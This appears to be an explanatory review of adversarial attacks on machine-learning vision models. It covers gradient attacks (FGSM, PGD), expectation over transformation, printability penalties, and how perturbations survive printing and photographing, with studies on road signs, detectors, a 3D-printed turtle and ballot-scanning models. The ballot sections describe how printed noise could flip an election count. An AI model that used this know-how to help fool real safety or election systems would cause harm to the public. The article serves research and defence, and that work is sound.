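# How adversarial attacks are adapted to different domains, digital and physical

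## What is an adversarial attack, and what does a domain add to it?

An adversarial attack deliberately alters an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. In the textbook case, a neural network classifies photographs, and the perturbation is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have since applied the idea to road signs, voice commands, malware, financial records and medical scans, and the attack takes a different form in each.

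These attacks happen after training, while the model is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them as "evasion" in its taxonomy, separate from "poisoning", which corrupts the data a model learns from. Evasion is older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could evade the linear filters then in use. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they produced a near-identical version that the network misclassified. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%, so the pattern of a change matters far more than its amount. Goodfellow,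 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, provided a fast way to compute such perturbations and a theory of why they exist.

### The standard problem

Most of the literature writes the attack as a single optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say), y is the correct label, and δ is the perturbation, with one number for each entry of x. The loss L is small when the model gives y a high probability and large when it does not. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that size. Szegedy and colleagues had instead posed the problem as a search for the smallest δ that produces a label of the attacker's choice. The fixed-budget version is still in use, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial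 Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) starts from it.

"Size" can mean several things. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and compare a faint haze over the whole picture with a few stark specks:

| Measure | What it records | Haze: all 10,000 pixels change by 0.03 | Specks: nine pixels go from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | The largest change to any one pixel | 0.03 | 1 |
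| l2 | The square root of the summed squares of the changes | 3 | 3 |
| l1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring their signs | 300 | 9 |
| l0 | The number of pixels that change | 10,000 | 9 |

An l∞ budget of 0.03 allows the haze but not the specks, an l0 budget of nine allows only the specks, and the two changes are equal in size under l2. None of the four measures closely matches human vision. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, is a large change by any of them, but people barely notice it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three of the measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but they acknowledge this limitation and add that each domain needs its own distance measure. Duhme and colleagues say the choice of ε is also often arbitrary. For their own comparisons, they tuned it until each model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level.

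To solve the problem, an attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The gradient of the loss gives exactly this: for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel brightens. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

On a standard set of handwritten digits, this one step with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. The change to the images is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

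Smaller steps do better. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a small step length α, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped any pixel that had strayed more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same procedure for any set S of allowed perturbations:

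x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Π moves the result back to the nearest input that S allows. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The model may still answer correctly on the best perturbation PGD finds, so papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, or robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still gets right under attack.

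An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, while a targeted attack chooses a wrong label in advance and lowers the model's loss for that label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also steered each image towards the label the model had rated least likely.

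### Access, surrogates and transfer

Computing a gradient requires the model's internals, which an attacker has in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. Grey-box cases lie between the two, such as when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attackers can often still query the model. Some systems return confidence scores, from which an attacker can estimate the gradient. When a system returns only the final label, the attacker has to use queries to find where the label changes. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

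A black-box attacker can also build a surrogate model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting examples on the real target. This works only to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool a model other than the one they were made for. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples did transfer, but unevenly. Six models of handwritten digits misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one another, depending on the pair. Between two similar networks, examples made for the larger fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction.

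### A linear example

The effect of small perturbations is easiest to calculate in a model without layers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products to get a score, and reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 10,000 lower it by 3. A sign that scored 2 now scores −1, and the classifier no longer reports it.

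If the classifier has 100 pixels and weights of ±0.1, the same change of 0.03 per pixel moves the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3, and the sign still scores 1.7. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this kind of change, with size ε per input, moves the score by ε·m·n. The extra pixels don't increase the effect of random noise. If each change of 0.03 were randomly positive or negative, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03 in either classifier.

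The example depends on the l∞ budget. Ten thousand changes of 0.03 have an l2 size of 3, and a hundred of them have an l2 size of 0.3, so an attacker with a fixed l2 budget would do equally well against both classifiers. How far the rule applies to deep networks is also disputed, and for them it is a rough intuition at best. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

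### What the standard problem leaves out

In the standard problem, the attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and delivers the result straight to the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable, and found no compelling case. Five questions cover what these rules omit, and their answers define a domain.

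The domain determines what an attacker can alter. In an image file, the attacker can change every pixel. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that physical attacks are limited to the object, because an attacker can't change surroundings such as the sky. A malware author, by contrast, writes the whole program and doesn't need an existing one to modify.

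The attacker also has to leave something intact, and keeping the change within a small ε is only one way to do that. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must make an undetectable change, preserve the content of a particular input, only avoid suspicion, or deliver some payload, and those under no constraint. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept visible changes as long as they can follow the fight. Malware must still run after it is modified. NIST notes that methods borrowed from images tend to produce examples that could not exist when applied to network traffic and programs.

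A domain also determines what the change passes through before it reaches the model. For a sign, this capture pipeline consists of printing, lighting, lens, sensor and image processing; for a spoken command, it consists of loudspeaker, room and microphone. The pipeline distorts the perturbation and can change which attack works best. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of models that read ballots, l2 and l∞ attacks did the most damage when the models read digital files, but after printing and scanning, an l1 attack did the most damage to three of the four models. Conversely, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes perturbations optimised for what a camera returns from a printout, which worked on paper but performed poorly on the original file.

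The amount of feedback an attacker gets depends on the domain. In the laboratory, the attacker can get gradients, scores or labels from the model, whereas a person who puts a sticker on a road sign may learn nothing until a car drives past.

The last question is what counts as success. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, separate model-level attacks, which make a model err in isolation, from system-level attacks, which manipulate the vehicle's surroundings until the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements. Model-level success does not guarantee system-level success. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks in a complete driving loop, and none produced a system-level effect such as a collision or a traffic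 violation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly argues for testing the whole surveillance pipeline, including whether an evasion persists over time. Judging success by the outcome also means comparing adversarial attacks with cruder methods. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

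### The problem rewritten

With these answers in place, the problem becomes:

maximise, over changes a in A, the average over conditions c of G( f( P(s, a, c) ) )

The attacker starts with a scene or file s and picks a change a from the set A, which contains every change the attacker can make while preserving whatever must stay intact. P is the capture pipeline, and c represents the conditions it runs under, such as distance, angle and light. The model f processes the output of P, and G scores how well the whole system's behaviour meets the attacker's goal. For a moving car, f processes successive frames and G depends on the entire approach. Feedback has no symbol because it affects only how the attacker can search for a good a.

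The standard problem is the special case in which A is the set of all perturbations of size at most ε, P adds the perturbation to the file, and G is the loss.

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a physical adversarial example as x + R(M(δ), c), where M is the manufacture of the pattern δ and R is its "re-sampling" by a camera or microphone under condition c. The paper replaces the small ε with a requirement that the result look natural enough to people, because manufacture and re-sampling leave too little of a perturbation that small. This is why most physical attacks on vision use a patch, a visible and confined pattern, while digital ones use faint noise. The formula applies manufacture and re-sampling only to the perturbation, whereas P acts on the whole scene, because a camera blurs the sign along with the sticker.

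### A photograph in a file and a sign on a pole

| Question | One photograph in a file | One printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker alter? | Every pixel, independently of the rest | The face of the sign, in colours a printer can produce |
| What must stay intact? | By convention, the look of the photograph, through a small ε | Enough of the sign's appearance that passers-by do not object; visible marks may be acceptable |
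| What lies between the change and the model? | Almost nothing: rounding to whole brightness levels, perhaps file compression | Printer, paper, weather, distance, angle, lens, sensor, image processing |
| What feedback does the attacker get? | Gradients with white-box access; otherwise scores or labels from queries | Photographs of trial prints, run through a surrogate model; perhaps the behaviour of a passing car |
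| What counts as success? | A wrong label for that image | A vehicle that acts on the wrong reading as it approaches |

The attack on the photograph is digital because it edits the data the model receives, while the attack on the sign is physical because it changes something in the world, which a sensor then records. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, breaks a physical attack into four steps: generating the perturbation, manufacturing the medium that carries it, capturing the image, and attacking the model with that image. The first step normally takes place on a computer and uses the same gradient methods as before, so in that sense physical attacks build on digital ones.

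Digital and physical attacks differ in how the altered input reaches the model. An altered recording is a digital attack when someone uploads it to a transcription service and a physical one when a loudspeaker plays it. Digital attacks are realistic against a spam filter or a malware scanner, because the attacker supplies the file. They are less realistic against a car's camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that direct access to a model's input is hard to obtain in the real world, and anyone who had broken far enough into a car's software to edit single pixels would probably have simpler ways to crash the car.

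## How much of a digital attack survives printing and photographing?

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well digital attacks survive printing and photographing. They computed adversarial examples for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and printed them on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light, then used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures from the photos. They did not adapt the perturbations for printing. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on randomly chosen images, with ε in brightness levels out of 255. Each row uses a separate sample of 102 images.

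| Attack | Adversarial file | Photo of the adversarial print | Photo of the clean print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps, ε = 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label, ε = 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label, ε = 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

At ε = 16, the attack that was most effective on digital files was least effective on photographs of prints. At ε = 4, the classifier did about as well on photographs of prints altered by this attack as on photographs of clean prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the attack's repeated small steps find subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

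Printing and photographing also cause mistakes themselves, so the raw error rate overstates the attack's effect. To allow for this, the paper defines a destruction rate. Among images that the model got right when clean and wrong when attacked, this is the share that the model gets right again after the photograph. For the one-step attack, the rate was 12.5% at ε = 16 and 61.1% at ε = 2. For the least-likely-label attack, it was 72.2% at ε = 16 and 90.3% at ε = 4.

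Printing only the files that fool the model with high confidence does not reliably improve an attack's odds of surviving. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the destruction rate of the one-step attack at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%, but that of the least-likely-label attack rose to 87.5%.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* repeated the procedure with six images, a colour laser printer and a newer phone. The classifier recognised five of the six clean images, both as files and on paper. After a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, it recognised none as files and three on paper. When the researchers instead photographed a fresh printout at every step of the attack and computed the loss from the photograph, the classifier recognised none on paper. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that this method can recover much of the effect an attack loses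 through printing and photographing.

### What the capture pipeline removes

A digital attack first loses information in printing. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that printers can reproduce only part of the colour range of a digital image, so some attacks add a penalty for unprintable colours. Even good equipment can produce large errors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) printed three patches on an industrial machine costing about $35,000 and compared photographs of the stickers with the original files. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference at any one pixel was 221 levels out of 255. These differences include errors from the camera as well as the printer.

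A narrow range of colours isn't necessarily a handicap, though. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns seen from almost directly overhead, restricted its patches to ink colours measured from real prints. These colours suited the attack well, and the paper rules out their narrow range or dullness as the reason. The larger problem may be that the printed colour differs from the one the attack was computed for. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, addresses this mismatch by photographing a printed colour chart and training a small network to predict how each digital colour will come out.

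Greys are also hard to reproduce, because a black-and-white laser printer has no grey ink. It simulates grey by dithering, or scattering black dots more or less densely. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) printed images of ballot bubbles at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned them at 200, so each scanned pixel covered a square of six by six printer dots. If each dot is either black or absent, such a square can show at most 37 shades, about 7/255 apart, so a perturbation of 4/255 is smaller than one step. The printed bubbles also came out darker and noisier than the files. Even without an attack, the accuracy of one small neural network fell from 100% to 75%.

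The picture also has to line up with the pixel grid for which the attacker computed the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues discarded any photograph in which the software missed a QR code, typically 3% to 6% of the images, so their results apply to well-aligned pictures. In a ballot scanner, the paper speeds up and slows down as it passes the sensor, which stretches the image, and software has to undo the stretching. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports that even perturbations computed from photographs raised the model's loss much less than digital ones did, and offers imperfect cropping as one of two reasons.

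In simulation, most adversarial examples survived changes in brightness or contrast alone. Kurakin and colleagues tested several distortions separately on 1,000 images, with ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the one-step attack and the basic many-step attack, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. These changes were uniform, whereas a shadow across half the picture or a coloured lamp would alter some parts or colours more than others.

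Blur and noise, which a lens and sensor introduce, were much more destructive, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the many-step attacks. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next largely cancels out. Many colour sensors smooth the image further because they record only one colour at each point and fill in the other two from the neighbours. Sensor readings also vary from one moment to the next. When Biton and colleagues photographed unchanging laboratory scenes every 30 seconds with three cameras, 78% of the pixels changed on average between consecutive shots, and the largest change averaged 75 levels.

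Finally, software resizes the picture to fit the model's input and often compresses it. In the simulations, JPEG compression, blur and noise were among the more destructive steps. Mahmood and colleagues found that shrinking an image from 224 × 224 pixels to 40 × 50 and enlarging it again removed most of the adversarial signal.

Resizing removes fine perturbations more easily than coarse ones. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked a detector, which locates objects in a picture as well as naming them. Small changes computed for single images hid all ten stop signs, but the detector found all ten again after the researchers halved the resolution and restored it. They also computed a heavier, plainly visible pattern to work across many frames of video. The detector found a sign carrying that pattern in 1 of 110 frames before resizing and in only 8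 after.

### 144,000 printed bubbles

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* provides the best controlled comparison of digital and printed attacks. In its scenario, an attacker who has taken over a ballot-printing company adds faint noise to the bubbles that voters fill in. The targeted models, which real counting machines don't use, classify greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels as blank or filled bubbles.

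The researchers trained four models: a linear SVM with 2,001 parameters, two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20), and CaiT, a transformer with 57 million parameters. They ran six attacks on each model. Three used a self-tuning version of PGD under l∞, l2 and l1 budgets, and three changed only a few pixels. They ran each attack at six budgets, using 1,000 bubbles per budget, half blank and half filled, which produced 144,000 adversarial examples across the four models. They printed all the examples on a laser printer, up to 96 to a page, then scanned and aligned the sheets. Before classifying each scanned bubble, they passed it through a denoiser, a network trained to remove the marks of printing.

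Six election-security experts looked at samples and picked the strongest noise they considered undetectable. The researchers used the most common choice for each attack. At those budgets, robust accuracy changed as follows between file and print:

| Model | l∞ attack, ε = 16/255 | l2 attack, ε = 2 | l1 attack, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.500 → 0.552 | 0.500 → 0.603 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.946 | 0.500 → 0.708 |
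| ResNet-20 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.989 | 0.000 → 0.971 |
| CaiT | 0.500 → 0.540 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 0.499 → 0.501 |

Half the bubbles are blank, so a model that reads every bubble as filled scores 0.500, the same as if it were guessing. The paper reports that models commonly misread all the blank bubbles at a given budget while still reading all the filled ones correctly, which is complete success for an attacker who prints blank ballots. If CaiT did this, its rise from 0.500 to 0.540 under the l∞ attack would mean that it read only 40 of the 500 blank bubbles correctly after printing.

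Under the same attack, ResNet-20 went from getting everything wrong to getting everything right. The contrast with CaiT is real, but it depends heavily on the chosen budget, as the results for other l∞ budgets show:

| Robust accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, file | 0.404 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-20, print | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.556 |
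| CaiT, file | 0.983 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| CaiT, print | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An attack on CaiT needs roughly twice the budget on paper to have the same effect as in a file. Against ResNet-20, a budget of 4/255 is enough to bring accuracy below one half in a file, but even 64/255 is not quite enough on paper. A printed attack with a budget of 16/255 brings CaiT's accuracy below one half, but not ResNet-20's.

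That budget is also high for CaiT. The experts most often chose 16/255 across all four models, but for CaiT they all chose 4/255 or 8/255. At 8/255, the printed l∞ attack left CaiT with a robust accuracy of 0.970. The printed l2 attack was more effective at a budget most of the experts accepted. Four of the six accepted a budget of 2 or more for CaiT, and at 2 the attack reduced accuracy to 0.503.

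The l1 attack did best in print on three of the four models, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems. On CaiT it beat the l2 attack by only 0.002, or two bubbles in a thousand. On ResNet-20 no attack at these budgets took accuracy below 0.971, and the model scored lower on clean printed bubbles (0.976) than on bubbles under the l∞ attack (1.000). An attack should not improve accuracy, so the clean and attacked sets are probably not strictly comparable, and differences of two or three percentage points mean little. The order of the attacks clearly changed only on VGG-16, where l1 was the weakest of the three attacks in the table on the digital file and the strongest in print.

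Attacks whose printed perturbations more closely matched their digital originals were not consistently more successful, by any of three standard measures of similarity. By two of the three, the closest match came from an attack that changes a single pixel, and that attack fooled none of the models once printed. But it had hardly fooled them as a digital file either, so the comparison mixes how well a perturbation survives with how strong it was to begin with.

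Mahmood and colleagues, in the earlier ballot study, tested only blank bubbles, which makes their results easier to interpret. With an l∞ budget of 16/255, all six of their models misread every blank bubble in the digital files. After printing, the share of attacked bubbles read correctly was 0% for the SVM, 13.6% for CaiT, 84.4% for Twins (another transformer), 96.2% for ResNet-20, and 100% for VGG-16 and a small convolutional network. The SVM and CaiT were the weak models in both studies. Vulnerability on the file did not predict vulnerability on paper. At 4/255, Twins read only 4.4% of the attacked files correctly, but 84.2% of the prints. CaiT read every file correctly at that budget, yet it did much worse than Twins on paper at 16/255.

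In both ballot studies, the researchers computed the attacks using only the classifier, without the printer, scanner or denoiser. Mahmood and colleagues describe their attacks as "unaware" of the noise from printing and scanning. The score of 1.000 for ResNet-20 therefore shows how much an unadapted attack loses, but an attacker who owned the same printer and optimised for it might still succeed. The printed results are better read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

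They also combine the effect of the printer with that of the denoiser. Mahmood and colleagues note that their denoiser blurs the image, and blur was among the most destructive distortions in the 2016 simulations. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the denoiser, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in the optimisation.

Even if only a small share of attacks survive, they can change an election result. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race in which one candidate leads by 41.5% to 39.5% and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Suppose every ballot carries the altered bubble and the machine misreads one in ten. It counts the misread blank ballots as votes for the trailing candidate and detects two marks on the leader's misread ballots. If 30% of the voters warned about a double mark submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses those votes. The trailing candidate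 then wins by 40.7% to about 40.3%, although the model's robust accuracy is 90%.

### Printed patches on objects

Ballots are flat and are scanned under fixed light. Biton and colleagues made a similar comparison with patches on five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant). They computed patches for two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and photographed the objects from half a metre away. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 0.97. A patch pasted into the image file lowered it to 0.66, but the same patch printed as a sticker lowered it only to 0.90. By this measure, a little under a quarter of the effect survived.

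The average combines very different results for different objects. YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the sticker. Its confidence in the stop sign fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch but only to 0.99 with the sticker. For the potted plant, confidence was higher with the sticker (0.87) than with no patch (0.81), so some of the variation is unrelated to the attack. A detector can also still report an object after its confidence drops. In a system that reports anything above 0.5, no sticker would have hidden any object, and the digital patches would have hidden only the cup and the plant, and only from YOLOv3.

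The comparison covers only two older detectors, with one attack for each, run at the default settings of a software library. It also motivates the paper's own proposal to optimise the patch on the real object with a projector. A stronger digital attack might have kept more of its effect in print.

Lu and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2017, with patterns covering a whole stop sign. They optimised three patterns on video frames, then printed them, stuck them to a real sign and filmed it from a passing car. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign:

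| Pattern | Edited into video | Printed and filmed | Unaltered sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, much more heavily altered | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly lowered detection when printed. The unaltered sign was harder to detect because it was smaller (20 inches across, against 30 for the altered signs), so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect. A physical test needs an unaltered object for comparison because the detector can miss that too. Here it missed the ordinary sign in a quarter to a half of the frames (last column), and without that figure a reader might attribute all the misses to the attack.

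Across the wider literature, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) also found that digital attacks had higher success rates than physical ones in every domain that had both. Its dataset, built to help organisations estimate their risks, covers papers since 2010 from prominent conferences and journals, and records the success rate of each attack in digital and physical form. Text had no physical attacks, while speech had a notably high share, at 14.5%.

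A language model, GPT-4o, extracted these records from the papers. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy score of 0.8, so errors are common enough to make small differences between domains unreliable. The dataset also pools different attacks on different models, with different definitions of success. A physical attack is often a large visible patch, while a digital one may be invisible noise. The pooled gap therefore doesn't measure how much effectiveness any one attack loses when printed and photographed, and it may understate that loss if researchers seldom publish physical attacks that failed.

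## How are attacks built to work in the physical world?

An attacker can account for the printer and camera when designing an attack, which neither ballot study did. In July 2017, researchers publicly disagreed about how much this would help.

Five months before publishing the stop-sign patterns described above, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera is itself a defence. A car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and each view gives the model a different set of pixels. A perturbation that works in one view should fail in most others, and the car could correct a few wrong predictions by taking the majority over recent frames.

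To test this, they used the detector YOLO to compute perturbations for photographs of 100 stop signs, then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them again. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had no visible effect. The researchers also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise performed about equally well on altered and unaltered prints.

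One of Lu and colleagues' attacks worked better from further away. They made a second set of perturbations for a traffic-sign classifier and tested these on YOLO too. At half a metre, YOLO detected signs altered by the one-step attack 70% as often as unaltered ones, but at 1.5 metres only 23% as often. The test involved only 30 signs, but Lu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that these perturbations were coarser and so remained visible from further away. Distance therefore doesn't weaken every pattern, since each has a distance at which it works best. The paper left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

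An answer came within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one by only 0.2% let the classifier recognise the cat in it again. But Athalye also presented a picture of a cat that the classifier mistook for a desktop computer at many scales and angles.

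### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the wrong label for one image. EOT raises it on average over many simulated views:

maximise over x′ the average, over t drawn from T, of [ log Pr(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

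Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Each t is a transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, that simulates the capture pipeline under one set of conditions. The attacker draws t from the distribution T. The first term is higher when the model gives the target label a higher probability after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, measured by applying the same transformation to both images and comparing them in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The weight λ replaces the fixed budget ε.

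The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and run the model on the results.
3. For each result, work backwards through the model and the transformation to find how every pixel of x′ affects the objective.
4. Average these gradients and move x′ a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Clip any colour that has left the valid range, then start again with new transformations.

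A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose two patterns shift a model's score by the amounts below, and a shift of 3 is enough to fool it:

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Views in which it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.67 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

An attacker who optimises for the first view alone picks A, which works only in that view, but optimising for the average across all three views leads to B, which works in all of them.

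A plain average can still favour an attack that works in only one view. If A shifted the score by 13 in the first view, its average would be 4.67, higher than B's. The logarithm in EOT makes this less likely. Raising the target's probability from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.01 to the objective, while raising it from 1% to 10% adds 2.3, so the objective rises most when the attack improves in views where it is failing.

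### The turtle

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. The classifier, Inception v3, gave the target label in 96.4% of simulated views on average. These views included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and scales from 0.9 to 1.4.

For a solid object, x is the texture that covers its surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole rendering is Mx + b. The renderer supplies a new M and b for every pose. Because Mx + b is easy to differentiate, the attacker can calculate how a change to the surface alters the picture, which is a simple case of differentiable rendering. Across 200 combinations of object and target label, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of poses on average,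 with wide variation between combinations.

The researchers then made two objects on a colour 3D printer. They added to T the errors they expected from printing and photography: light from half to twice its normal strength, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and camera noise. They took 100 photographs of each object while moving around it:

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
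|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be read as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to be read as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it misclassified the altered prints as something other than the target, many of its answers were still close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

The turtle showed that one physical object can fool a classifier from many sides, which answers much of the question Lu and colleagues had left open. But it didn't test their argument about cars. The simulated camera distance varied by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3 units, whereas a sign appears ten times larger as a car approaches from 50 metres to 5. The turtle also fooled a classifier whose internals the researchers knew, not a detector. Lu and colleagues themselves later fooled detectors.

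EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work on views outside T, and widening T generally requires a larger perturbation. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated solid objects than for the flat photographs.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

EOT can treat a printer's colour errors as one more random transformation, which suits a printer whose errors vary from print to print. Many attacks instead add two penalties to the objective. The first is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. A common version adds up, over every pixel p of the pattern, the distance to the nearest colour c on a list of printable ones:

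NPS = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

A printable colour costs nothing. The optimiser may still choose an unprintable one if the attack gains enough from it.

The second penalty, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which uses both penalties, defines it as the average over all pixels of

√( (p_(i,j+1) − p_(i,j))² + (p_(i+1,j) − p_(i,j))² )

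The differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 3 in the row 0, 1, 0, 1 but only 1 in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, so the penalty favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle. Broad areas survive blur and distance better, which fits the result for the coarser patterns at 1.5 metres.

Most attacks use a generic palette of printable colours. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* tested the effect of using a palette measured from a real printer instead. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the scanned colours were 46% less saturated on average. They then optimised patches that differed only in the palette, with three runs for each palette, and pasted them onto vehicles in simulated aerial images. The targets included segmentation models, which label every pixel.

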